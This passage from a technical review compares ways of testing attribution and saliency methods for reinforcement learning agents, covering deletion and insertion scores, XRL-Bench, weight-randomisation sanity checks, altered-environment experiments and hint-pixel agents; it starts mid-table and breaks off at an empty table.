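| Look-up table (2021) | Best gradient method | +0.92 (0.32) | +1.17 (0.17) |
| | Rudder | +1.76 (0.17) | +0.96 (0.10) |
| | Attention RNN | +0.44 (0.06) | +0.57 (0.04) |
| | Rationale Net | +1.68 (0.50) | +1.21 (0.16) |
| | EDGE | +2.91 (0.32) | +1.21 (0.13) |
| Further training (2023) | Value-max | +1.07 (0.12) | +0.70 (0.20) |
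| | LazyMDP | +0.12 (0.12) | +0.97 (0.06) |
| | EDGE | +0.07 (0.12) | +1.03 (0.12) |
| | StateMask | +2.42 (0.18) | +1.37 (0.12) |

These gains are small. Each run consisted of 500 games. Over 500 independent games, a win rate between 25 and 75 per cent has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points from chance alone. The reported spreads are much smaller, so the repeats were probably not independent and the spreads may understate the uncertainty.

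The ranking also depends on the repair method. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the look-up repair in You-Shall-Not-Pass, the steps EDGE selected gave no improvement, compared with +2.91 in the original study. Value-max gave +0.75 and StateMask gave +0.25. No method helped in Kick-And-Defend.

RICE provides the only direct comparison here with Integrated Gradients on standard locomotion tasks. It picked critical steps with different methods and retrained the agent from a mixture of these steps and its normal starting positions. AIRS is another method for ranking steps. The table shows the return before retraining and how much each choice of steps raised it. The brackets give the standard deviation of the return, not of the increase.

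| Task | Return before | Gain: random steps | Gain: IG | Gain: AIRS | Gain: RICE mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559.4 (19.2) | +89.5 (39.1) | +93.8 (14.2) | +95.1 (8.1) | +104.5 (21.0) |
| Walker2d | 3768.8 (18.7) | +200.9 (6.4) | +203.4 (4.8) | +207.6 (2.4) | +214.0 (3.2) |
| Reacher | −5.79 (0.73) | +2.68 (0.42) | +2.80 (0.31) | +2.90 (0.19) | +3.13 (0.03) |
| HalfCheetah | 2024.1 (28.3) | +107.9 (0.8) | +108.7 (0.8) | +109.9 (2.5) | +114.8 (3.2) |

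RICE's mask gives the largest improvement in every task, but retraining from randomly chosen steps achieves 86 to 94 per cent of that improvement. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the retraining, not from the explanation. The difference between IG and random steps is within the spread in Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher, and about one standard deviation in HalfCheetah. The comparison also doesn't test fidelity because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a step can be critical for the return even when the agent already takes the best action there, and further training from such a step helps little.

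### MAGIC-MASK

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends StateMask to several agents that share information about which states they have already tested with random actions. Each agent has its own mask network and takes a random action instead of its own when the network's output is 0.5 or lower. One term of the loss pulls the average output towards 0.5. An output of 0.5 at every step would satisfy that term without distinguishing between steps, so the explanation depends on the other terms, which reward fidelity and preserving the return.

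The tasks were Connect 4, the card game Doudizhu, Pong, motorway driving and simulated football. Maliha and Hougen describe them as covering discrete and continuous settings, but none involves locomotion or joint torques, so they provide no evidence about continuous control of robots.

In the driving task, random actions at the steps MAGIC-MASK identified as critical reduced the reward by 15.0 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for StateMask, over three runs with a standard deviation of at most 0.3. Maliha and Hougen first explain that a larger drop means a better choice of steps, but then describe their own result as the smallest drop and a sign of robustness. The comparison is also hard to interpret because MAGIC-MASK trains the agents together with their masks, so a larger drop could mean either better explanations or agents that cope less well with disturbances.

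### Is a random torque "no decision"?

To measure whether a decision mattered, one has to say what would have happened without it. Cheng and colleagues describe the importance that RICE's mask network learns as approximately

Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)]

where a is the agent's action and a′ a random one. The second term works like the baseline in IG, so a different replacement action can change which steps are important.

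A random action in Pong is one of six that the agent might have chosen anyway, but a uniformly random torque in continuous control is often much stronger than anything the policy would apply at that moment. If the policy's command is c and the range is −1 to 1, a random command differs from it by (1 + c²)/2 on average, which is at least 0.5 and reaches that minimum when c is zero.

Suppose the balancing robot stands still and upright, and its policy sends a command of zero. Replacing that command with zero torque would change nothing, so the step is unimportant under that replacement. Under random replacement the same step is critical, because a strong random push could topple the robot. When the robot leans far forward and its command is 0.987, both replacements change the command by 0.987 on average, and the step is likely to matter either way.

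The effect of masking also depends on how often the controller sends commands. StateMask draws a new random action at every masked step, so over a long run of masked steps the effects partly cancel out. A single random command has a standard deviation of 0.58, while the average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.18. For a heavy robot that receives hundreds of commands per second, a long run of random torques may have much the same effect as switching the motor off. With the same policy on a slower controller, each torque would last longer and push the robot harder.

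Other replacements include repeating the previous torque and using the average torque from similar situations. Repeating the previous torque resembles a controller that freezes, so it suits an engineer worried about that failure, while zero torque suits one worried about power cuts. StateMask and RICE use uniformly random actions in both training and testing, so their fidelity scores cannot show whether the same steps would be critical with any of these replacements.

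## Fidelity scores based on removing inputs

Different attribution methods often highlight different inputs for the same decision. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) applied several methods to neural networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. For one type of network, the plain gradient assigned about 60 per cent of the credit to the customers' demand and the vehicle's capacity, while IG assigned over 40 per cent to delivery time windows. To choose between such attributions, researchers usually remove the inputs that each one ranks highest and measure how the policy responds.

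### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve follows the target F as features disappear from the observation, most important first. An insertion curve starts from an observation made entirely of replacement values and restores the features in the same order. With n features, the scores are the average heights of the two curves, where k runs from 1 to n:

deletion = (1/n) Σₖ F(s without its top k features)

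insertion = (1/n) Σₖ F(s with only its top k features)

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas for image classifiers, with the probability of the predicted class as F. A good ranking makes this probability fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Zuo and colleagues used the same idea to test VisionMask, but stopped each curve after a chosen fraction of the pixels.

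For the balancing robot at (1, 1, 0.5), F can be the motor command, which starts at 0.987. With zeros as replacement values, three possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking | Command after one removal | After two | After three | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, second tilt, rate | 0.905 | 0.462 | 0 | 0.456 | 0.904 |
| Tilt, rate, second tilt | 0.905 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.884 |
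| Rate, tilt, second tilt | 0.964 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.785 |

The ranking with both tilt readings on top does best on both scores. IG and Shapley values with a zero baseline produce this ranking, while the plain gradient gives all three inputs the same attribution and so doesn't rank them. The curves depend only on the order of the features, so they can't be used to tell whether a tilt reading deserves twice as much credit as the rate or ten times as much.

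Unlike a probability, a motor command can also be negative. If the robot leans equally far the other way, at (−1, −1, −0.5), every number in the table changes sign. The best ranking then has a deletion score of −0.456 and the worst has −0.575, so choosing the lowest score would select the worst ranking. For torques, one can instead plot the distance between the new action and the original one. A good ranking then makes the deletion curve rise quickly.

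### Keeping only the top features

A simpler test fixes the number of features k and asks how well the policy reproduces its action from those features alone:

action error = ‖π(s with only its top k features) − π(s)‖²

This is also the first term of the mask losses for continuous actions.

In text classification, researchers call this kind of test sufficiency. Its counterpart, comprehensiveness, removes the top features and measures how much the output changes. The two tests can rank features differently. Suppose the robot leans forward while swinging back fast, at (1, 1, −2), where its command is zero. With only one tilt reading the command is 0.762, which is closer to zero than the −0.964 it gives with only the rate, so the tilt reading scores higher on sufficiency. But the rate scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing it changes the command by 0.964, while removing that tilt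 reading changes it by 0.762.

Infidelity, a third score, treats the attribution as a prediction. If φᵢ is the predicted change in F per unit of feature i, and I is a random disturbance of the observation, then

infidelity = E[(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (F(s) − F(s − I)))²]

A lower score is better, but which method scores better depends on the disturbance. At (1, 1, 0.5), the gradient predicts that lowering one tilt reading by 0.1 will reduce the command by 0.0027, and the actual reduction is 0.0029. The average slope used by IG predicts a reduction of 0.039 for the same change. If the disturbance sets all three inputs to zero, the command drops by 0.987, which IG predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts a drop of 0.066.

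In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of these three scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They describe a fidelity score as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their view, the word "faithful" does not determine these choices, so whoever runs the test must justify them by the explanation's purpose. For example, an engineer worried about small sensor errors could justify using small disturbances, while one worried about a dead sensor could justify using the value it would send.

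### XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, built a benchmark for comparing attribution methods on reinforcement learning agents. Two of its scores use small random noise instead of removal. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in the policy's output when Gaussian noise disturbs the k highest-ranked features:

PGI = E[ |F(s) − F(s′)| ]

where s′ is the disturbed observation. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula with noise on the k lowest-ranked features. A good attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

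For the balancing robot, PGI and PGU cannot separate good rankings from bad ones. The command depends only on the sum of the inputs, so equal noise has the same effect on any of them. At the observation (1, 1, 0.5), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on any single input changes the command by about 0.002 on average. PGI and PGU measure sensitivity near the current observation, much as the gradient does, while a deletion curve measures the effect of removing an input entirely.

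The other two fidelity scores replace features with zeros and count how often the agent's action stays the same. AIM zeroes the important features, so lower is better, and AUM the unimportant ones, so higher is better. Xiong and colleagues calculated all four scores over a range of values of k and used the area under each curve.

They tested seven methods on four tasks with named numerical inputs, and five of the methods on two games with images. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are two fast approximations of Shapley values that use the network's gradients or a similar backward pass. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced themselves, first trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the policy and then computes Shapley values for the trees. The remaining methods were IG, LIME, SARFA and the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues. The table shows which method came first on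 each score:

| Environment | Actions | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty (basketball) | 52 | TabularSHAP | TabularSHAP | LIME | LIME |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | TabularSHAP | TabularSHAP | LIME | LIME |
| Cart Pole | 2 | TabularSHAP | TabularSHAP | GradientSHAP | IG |
| Flappy Bird | 2 | TabularSHAP | SARFA | IG | TabularSHAP |
| Breakout (images) | 4 | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | IG | DeepSHAP |
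| Pong (images) | 6 | DeepSHAP | IG | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP |

All six agents choose from a list of actions, so XRL-Bench has no continuous-control task. Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, is the closest to the balancing robot. On Cart Pole, TabularSHAP beat IG on AIM, 0.134 against 0.260, but IG had the higher PGI, 0.654 against 0.452. TabularSHAP's PGU was 0.522, so noise on the features it ranked lowest changed the output more than noise on the features it ranked highest. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise, saying that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis. But TabularSHAP's best results depend on replacing features with zeros, which is also a perturbation.

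The comparison also favors methods with signed scores. A strongly negative score can mark an important feature, so Xiong and colleagues ranked features both by signed score and by magnitude, then reported the better result. SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues produce only positive scores, so they had only one ranking. The tables give no measure of random variation, although some leads are tiny. In Cart Pole, GradientSHAP's PGI is 0.655 and IG's is 0.654.

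In Flappy Bird, the agent flaps about one-tenth as often as it does nothing. Every method except TabularSHAP failed this test, because replacing the important features with zeros left the action unchanged more often than replacing the unimportant ones.

TabularSHAP also helped the developers of a combat game find why their agent attacked twice before using a special skill. The attribution highlighted the input that indicated whether the skill was available. A programming error had made that input wrong, and the agent learned the intended move after the developers fixed the error. An attribution can evidently be useful for debugging even if its PGI is mediocre.

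### Stability

XRL-Bench measures stability separately from fidelity. Relative input stability compares the attribution φ(s) with the attributions of nearby observations s′:

RIS = max over s′ of ‖(φ(s) − φ(s′)) / φ(s)‖ / ‖(s − s′) / s‖

The divisions inside the norms apply to each feature separately, and a small minimum keeps the main denominator from reaching zero. Lower values mean a small relative change in the observation causes a small relative change in the scores.

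RIS measures how consistent an attribution method is, which matters to someone comparing maps over time, but a good RIS is not evidence that the maps are right. An attribution that gives every sensor a score of 1 at every observation has a perfect RIS of zero but contains no information about the policy. If a policy switches abruptly from one sensor to another, a faithful attribution must also change abruptly. In Dunk City Dynasty, LIME was the least stable of the seven methods, with an RIS of 1.901, but had the best PGI and PGU. DeepSHAP was the most stable method in three of the six environments, and IG in two.

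### Reconstructing the action

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead asked whether someone who had only the attributions could work out what the agent did. Their procedure computes each feature's attribution for every available action and assigns the feature to the action with the highest score. In Pac-Man, for example, food to the west might be assigned to the action of going west. The procedure then predicts the action assigned to the most features within a chosen distance of the agent. The agreement score is the share of observations in which this prediction matches the agent's action.

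They compared IG, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, SARFA and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. Occlusion gave the highest agreement in Pac-Man and Breakout. In Pac-Man, it scored 0.66 when the agent received object positions as input and 0.37 when it received an image. Giving nearby features more weight in the vote raised the 0.66 to 0.68. In Breakout, the best score was 0.46. In Space Invaders, the plain gradient scored highest without this weighting, at 0.34, and SmoothGrad scored highest with it, at 0.31.

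Random guessing among Pac-Man's four directions would be right about a quarter of the time, so 0.37 is a modest result. Chen and colleagues also defined distance by hand for each game (in Breakout, the number of bricks in the way) and chose the distance that maximised agreement. They suggest that IG did poorly because its path runs through meaningless game states and its zero baseline has no clear meaning.

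The score depends on the voting rule as well as the attributions. Suppose two pieces of food pull the agent slightly west and a ghost pushes it strongly east. An accurate attribution would record all three effects, but the voting rule counts them equally and predicts west. The results therefore favour occlusion only for this kind of reconstruction in these games, not perturbation methods in general.

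A similar test would be too easy to pass in continuous control. For any complete method, the scores plus the baseline's output equal the torque exactly, even if the method divides the credit badly among the inputs.

### Single actions, whole episodes and retraining

The tests so far are open-loop, meaning that they alter a recorded observation and measure only the effect on the immediate action. A closed-loop test lets the agent act on altered observations and measures the return or task success. Cheng and colleagues' survey describes a common version for reinforcement learning, which either removes what the explanation marks as critical and checks whether performance falls sharply, or removes the rest and checks that performance barely changes.

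A researcher can also train a new policy on only the selected features and measure its return, as in an experiment with a four-legged robot. This avoids testing a policy on kinds of input it never saw in training. But the new policy may use the remaining inputs differently, so its return may not show which inputs the original policy relied on. For example, a balancing robot retrained without its second tilt sensor could perform just as well, even though the original policy relied on both sensors equally.

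Kim and Park found, using a simulated robot arm, that ranking inputs by their effect on the immediate action can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on task success. The arm's policy, OpenVLA-OFT, learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Kim and Park ranked 12 to 24 items per task, each of them one kind of input during one phase of the task. For the task-success ranking, they estimated Shapley values from repeated runs, using 128 random orders of the items. With this method, a task with 20 items needs 2,688 runs, while an exact calculation would need more than a million.

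They then tested several rankings by removing or keeping the top one to five items and rerunning the task. Deletion here measures the loss of success and insertion measures the success that remains, so higher is better for both. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for task success | 0.104 (0.050–0.163) | 0.810 (0.746–0.861) |
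| Loss of success when one item is removed | 0.017 (0.002–0.035) | 0.780 (0.697–0.851) |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.030 (0.002–0.062) | 0.670 (0.548–0.777) |
| Random | 0.005 (0.001–0.009) | 0.278 (0.228–0.325) |

The intervals for the Shapley and immediate-action rankings overlap, but the Shapley ranking did clearly better on both measures when the two were compared within each task. Kim and Park do not report how closely the two rankings agree. The immediate-action ranking still did far better than chance on deletion, so an open-loop test may be a reasonable first filter when thousands of runs are impractical. The gap between the rankings could differ for policies that learn by trial and error, because they have practised recovering from their own mistakes.

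### Unfamiliar inputs

A policy may react strongly to an altered observation because the change removed information or because the policy has never encountered such an input. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which presents a method for explaining image classifiers, states that deletion and insertion tend to create outliers. It takes the usual approach of using blurred images as replacements to reduce the problem. It also calls visual assessment the gold standard for comparing maps, but a map that looks right may still misrepresent what the network used.

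Unfamiliar inputs affect deletion and insertion at different steps. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) argues that deletion is more relevant because it tests inputs near the original, while insertion tests inputs near the baseline. The early steps also influence both scores the most. For example, when insertion restores the balancing robot's first tilt reading, the policy receives the impossible observation (1, 0, 0).

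More realistic replacement values help, and conditional removal avoids impossible combinations if its model of the observations is accurate. An easier precaution is to repeat the test with several kinds of replacement. Kim and Park replaced camera images with an average image, plain grey, a blur and random noise. Rank correlations between any two of the resulting rankings were between 0.734 and 0.816, where 1 means identical, and each pair shared most of its top three items. This makes it unlikely that one odd replacement produced the ranking, though all four could distort the policy's output in similar ways.

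Removing inputs can give a policy observations unlike those it saw in training. Retraining on the altered observations fixes this, but the test then measures a different policy. Adding small noise instead, as in PGI, keeps observations close to those seen in training but reveals little about what would happen if a sensor failed.

### Sensors that cover for one another

Redundant sensors can make an important input look useless, as the balancing robot's two tilt sensors did under conditional removal. With the same tilts and rates, deleting one tilt reading leaves the command at 0.987, and deleting both lowers it to 0.041.

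This affects the scores of whole rankings. The ranking (tilt, second tilt, rate) has a deletion score of 0.342. The ranking (tilt, rate, second tilt) scores 0.644, slightly worse than the 0.631 for putting the rate first. So a ranking that correctly starts with a tilt reading can score worse than one that starts with the rate, only because it places the second tilt reading last.

Testing inputs one at a time has a similar weakness on the robot arm. Ranking items by how much success drops when each is removed worked almost as well as Shapley values on deletion (0.780 against 0.810), but much worse on insertion (0.017 against 0.104). This may be because removing a single item shows whether the arm needs it, but not which items work together when most of the others are missing.

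Inputs can also replace one another over time. Kim and Park selected 1,046 pairs of items that seemed to overlap because the two items together contributed less than the sum of their separate effects. In these pairs, the later item's contribution to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier item was missing, but selecting pairs this way makes such a rise almost inevitable. A fairer check retested 38 pairs under new combinations of the other inputs. The overlap persisted on average, at −0.066, where zero means that the two effects add up, but it varied between pairs.

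Removing related inputs together solves this problem. An engineer who knows that two sensors measure the same angle can treat them as one feature, and for the balancing robot this makes the importance of tilt obvious. If the engineer doesn't know which inputs are related, they can test every pair. A robot with 17 inputs has 136 pairs, which is manageable in an open-loop test but slow if every test needs many runs. Testing pairs would still miss a group of three sensors in which any one can replace the other two.

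### Training on the test

The third problem is circularity. If a method is trained directly to improve a fidelity score, a high score shows that training worked but is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. VisionMask's accuracy has this problem to some degree. *Learn to Rank* is the clearest case because its method optimises the deletion and insertion scores directly.

Sorting pixels by importance is an abrupt operation, so a small change in the scores usually leaves the order unchanged and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Schinagl and colleagues replace the sorting with a soft version in which each region of an image partly occupies several places in the ranking. Their explainer network then minimises

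L = λ_del × deletion − λ_ins × insertion

with equal weights. The image classifier that it explains stays frozen.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the explainer had a deletion score of 0.138, compared with 0.186 for IG, and an insertion score of 0.611, compared with 0.554. Three further training steps on each image improved the explainer's scores to 0.122 and 0.649. Optimising the score is therefore an advantage but does not guarantee the best result, since TIS, a competing method that removes parts of the image to see what matters, had a better insertion score (0.638) than the explainer without the extra steps.

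Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on individual pixels could exploit fine patterns that happen to confuse the classifier. Their method therefore ranks larger regions instead of single pixels, varies their size and position during training, and penalises isolated peaks.

The researchers also evaluated the new explainer on measures outside its training objective. The most informative comparison is with MDA, which optimises a map separately for every image. On insertion minus deletion, the new explainer scored 0.716 and MDA 0.624. MDA scored higher, 0.497 to 0.471, on a measure that also takes the size of the scores into account. The explainer scored higher again, 0.555 to 0.498, on a measure that fills removed regions with estimates from their surroundings. Its advantage therefore extends beyond the training objective but depends on the measure. All three measures remove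 parts of the image, so they could share the same flaws. The researchers also checked how well the maps cover the objects in the photographs, but a classifier may rely on the background, so good coverage does not guarantee fidelity.

In a further experiment, Schinagl and colleagues gave the classifier a known shortcut by retraining it with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses. The retrained classifier recognised all the sunglasses photographs that had the circle. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, but its map shifted to the circle as it took up to five further steps with the retrained classifier. The result rests on example images, but it is harder to dismiss as circular reasoning than a better deletion score, because the researchers planted the shortcut themselves.

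## Tests with randomised networks, altered environments and known answers

The white circle in the sunglasses photographs made a good test because Schinagl and colleagues knew part of the answer in advance. Researchers can also randomise a network's weights, or change the environment, and check whether the attribution responds as it should. These tests don't score a method by deleting the inputs it ranked highest, so they avoid some of the problems with that approach.

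### Scrambling the weights

An attribution that looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one can't explain what the trained network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test attributions for image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised the labels with over 95 per cent accuracy, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

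The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which Rosynski and colleagues preferred for their Atari agents, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

In IG's maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the magnitude of their scores stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The magnitudes partly survive because one factor in them, the input's distance from the baseline, doesn't depend on the network.

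For the balancing robot at (1, 1, 0), for example, IG with a zero baseline gives the inputs scores of 0.482, 0.482 and 0. Replacing the original weights of 1 with random weights of −0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 changes the scores to −0.486, 0.777 and 0. The rate scores 0 with any weights because it equals its baseline value. Someone who looked only at magnitudes would conclude that the two tilt readings are important and the rate is irrelevant in both networks.

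The result can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the weight test to a classifier of medical images with a built-in attribution map. With all weights random, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the top tenth of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. IG changed more than the other methods, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

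Learned masks can also pass the network randomisation test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fitted soft masks to 100 ImageNet photographs, once for a trained classifier and once for a randomised one. The correlation between the two sets of masks was 0.278, and the regions they selected hardly overlapped.

A method that fails the weight test is unsuitable for debugging, unless the similarity between its scores before and after randomisation is an artefact of the measure. Sarpong and Commey describe such checks as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights would pass, but its scores would be meaningless. Reinforcement learning has no labels to shuffle, so only the weight test carries over directly.

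### Five methods on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) ran the weight test on five methods that alter the input: Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity, SARFA, LIME and RISE. Occlusion Sensitivity covers a square patch of the screen with one colour and measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value. Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output a Q-value for each action, playing MsPacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout.

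For 1,000 states of each game, they randomised the network layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the originals using three similarity measures. Some maps might differ only in sign, so they also compared each original with the negative of the new map and kept the higher similarity. To calibrate the measures, they confirmed that pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on average on all three.

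Most of the methods depended on the network's weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in the earlier study. LIME scored poorly on one measure, which compares edges. Huber and colleagues attributed this to LIME dividing the screen into regions whose borders stay the same whatever the network has learned.

Noise Sensitivity's maps barely changed when the output layer was randomised, although that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues tested two changes separately. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Measuring the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared change across all actions, made the maps depend much more strongly on the weights.

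They suspect that the original formula picks up general disturbance in the outputs. A short calculation supports this. Suppose that blurring a position changes the last hidden layer by Δh, and that wₖ contains the output weights for action k. The score is then

S = ½ Σₖ (wₖ · Δh)²

If the K output vectors have independent random entries with mean zero and variance τ², the average score is ½Kτ²‖Δh‖². On average, the ranking of positions therefore depends only on how much the blur changes the hidden layer, and the layers below determine that change. For a single action, however, the change in output is wₐ · Δh, so its size and sign depend on that action's weights.

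The squared change in a vector of torques has the same form, so Noise Sensitivity would probably keep the flaw if it were adapted to robots by summing the changes across all motors. An engineer could avoid this by scoring each motor separately. Huber and colleagues expect their finding about the formula to hold for non-visual agents with discrete actions, but note that continuous actions need further adjustments.

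### The best method changes with the question

Huber and colleagues also compared the five methods on insertion, revealing 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the screen. They left out deletion because it resembles the way these methods produce their maps. They made the hidden pixels either black or random, and measured either the chosen action's Q-value or its advantage over the average action. The Q-value partly reflects how good the situation is, while the advantage isolates the choice of action.

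They first tested 4,918 combinations of settings, such as patch sizes and colours, using insertion scores to choose among them. In the main comparison, Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA both used black patches and did poorly when the hidden pixels were random. In two games, random maps even beat every method on the advantage. Huber and colleagues then tried grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and blurring for SARFA. Outside Breakout, the best results were as follows:

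| Output measured | Hidden pixels black | Hidden pixels random |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | Occlusion Sensitivity with black | Occlusion Sensitivity with grey |
| Advantage | SARFA with black | SARFA with blur in two games, Occlusion Sensitivity with grey in Space Invaders |

The new settings did well with random pixels, but with black pixels they now scored about as badly as random maps. RISE came closest to doing well on all four versions of the test, though it was considerably worse than methods specialised for particular versions. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures.

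Tuning on insertion scores gives every method some advantage on the final test, as training did for Schinagl and colleagues' explainer. But Huber and colleagues looked for settings that worked in all four versions and found none, so the trade-off is unlikely to come from careless tuning.

The in-game score in MsPacman illustrates the difference between the two outputs. Most methods often highlighted it, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers inspected did. The score helps predict the value of a situation, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide what they want to know before they choose a method, because none of the five identifies the most relevant input in general.

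### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Randomising a network's weights tests the attribution method, while changing the environment tests an explanation drawn from a saliency map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen looked for such explanations in 90 papers. Of the 46 claims they found, 40 proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour rather than only describing what it focused on. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and in one case that evidence was more saliency maps. Some claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

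Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects a saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should follow. They tested three hypotheses of this kind using Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state directly. They made each map with three methods: the gradient, blurring and the removal of whole objects.

A tunnel through the bricks was bright on a Breakout agent's map, so the first hypothesis was that the agent aims the ball at the tunnel. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when the whole wall of bricks moves sideways. Instead, the tunnel became brighter when the wall moved right and dimmer when it moved left. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

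The second concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright in the saliency maps as the agent's own figure. The researchers suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route. They reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's rewards to different degrees, but the brightness of the score changed in almost the same way every time. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness were between 0.041 and 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

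The third hypothesis was that Amidar's enemies become brighter as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.275). When the researchers moved the enemies, no correlation exceeded 0.063 in either direction.

### Are saliency maps only exploratory?

From these results Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploration, not explanation. Their argument has four premises:

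1. A saliency map measures the effect of altered pixels. Most such alterations correspond to no possible change in the game, so the network's response to them may mean little.
2. People want explanations in terms of objects and behaviour over many frames, and several explanations can fit the same bright pixels.
3. If an explanation is right, the map should keep its pattern when the game changes but the relevant objects and relations stay the same.
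4. In the three case studies, plausible explanations failed this check.

It follows that a map can suggest a hypothesis but an experiment has to test it.

The third premise is the weakest. If a network has learned to aim at tunnels only on the right-hand side, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. The experiment would then refute the general claim about tunnels without showing any fault in the map. Huber and colleagues similarly object that a false hypothesis can come from a faulty map or from a person misreading a good one. In Amidar, the map was partly right, because tampering with the score did harm the agent, but its brightness couldn't indicate which kinds of tampering would do the most harm.

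The best reply to the demand for experiments is to run them and show that they can confirm predictions made from maps. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, averaged maps over many observations and added up the scores for each object. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network while keeping the total the same. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the attribution score in agents trained with DQN or a variant of it, and about 20 per cent in agents trained with A2C or PPO.

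These differences matched how the agents performed when the researchers recoloured the bricks. The DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Changing the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any of them. In Pong with two balls, the agents (20 per version) mostly went for the ball with the higher attribution, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

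Beylier and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method, and got similar patterns. This agreement is weaker evidence than the result with recoloured bricks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that, for internal features of a language model, how closely SHAP, IG and other methods agreed with each other did not predict how closely they matched the features' measured causal effects.

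In one of Beylier and colleagues' tasks, which involved continuous control, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press the button whose colour matched a display. The body's own sensors received more of the attribution score than the camera did, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the policy could memorise their positions. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres, the buttons received significantly more of the attribution score (p = 0.009). The new agents also performed much worse, with an average task score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents.

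The result fits the proposed explanation, but it comes from comparing different agents on tasks of different difficulty. Testing the original agents with the buttons moved would be more direct, since agents that reach from memory should miss.

With robots, changing the environment also avoids giving the policy impossible observations. If an engineer tips the balancing robot's body, both tilt sensors change together. Because they change together, the test can't show whether the network uses one sensor or both.

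### Hints at the top of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blurring method on agents that could cheat. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame and used the pixels' brightness to encode the action that a strong expert agent considered best. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. Control agents received random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents played at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

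The maps differed clearly in all three games, and the cheating agents' maps highlighted the hints. The control agents had similar pixels in the same place, so a method that highlighted anything conspicuous there would have failed the test.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout to 31 students, first without maps and then with them. They asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

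| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
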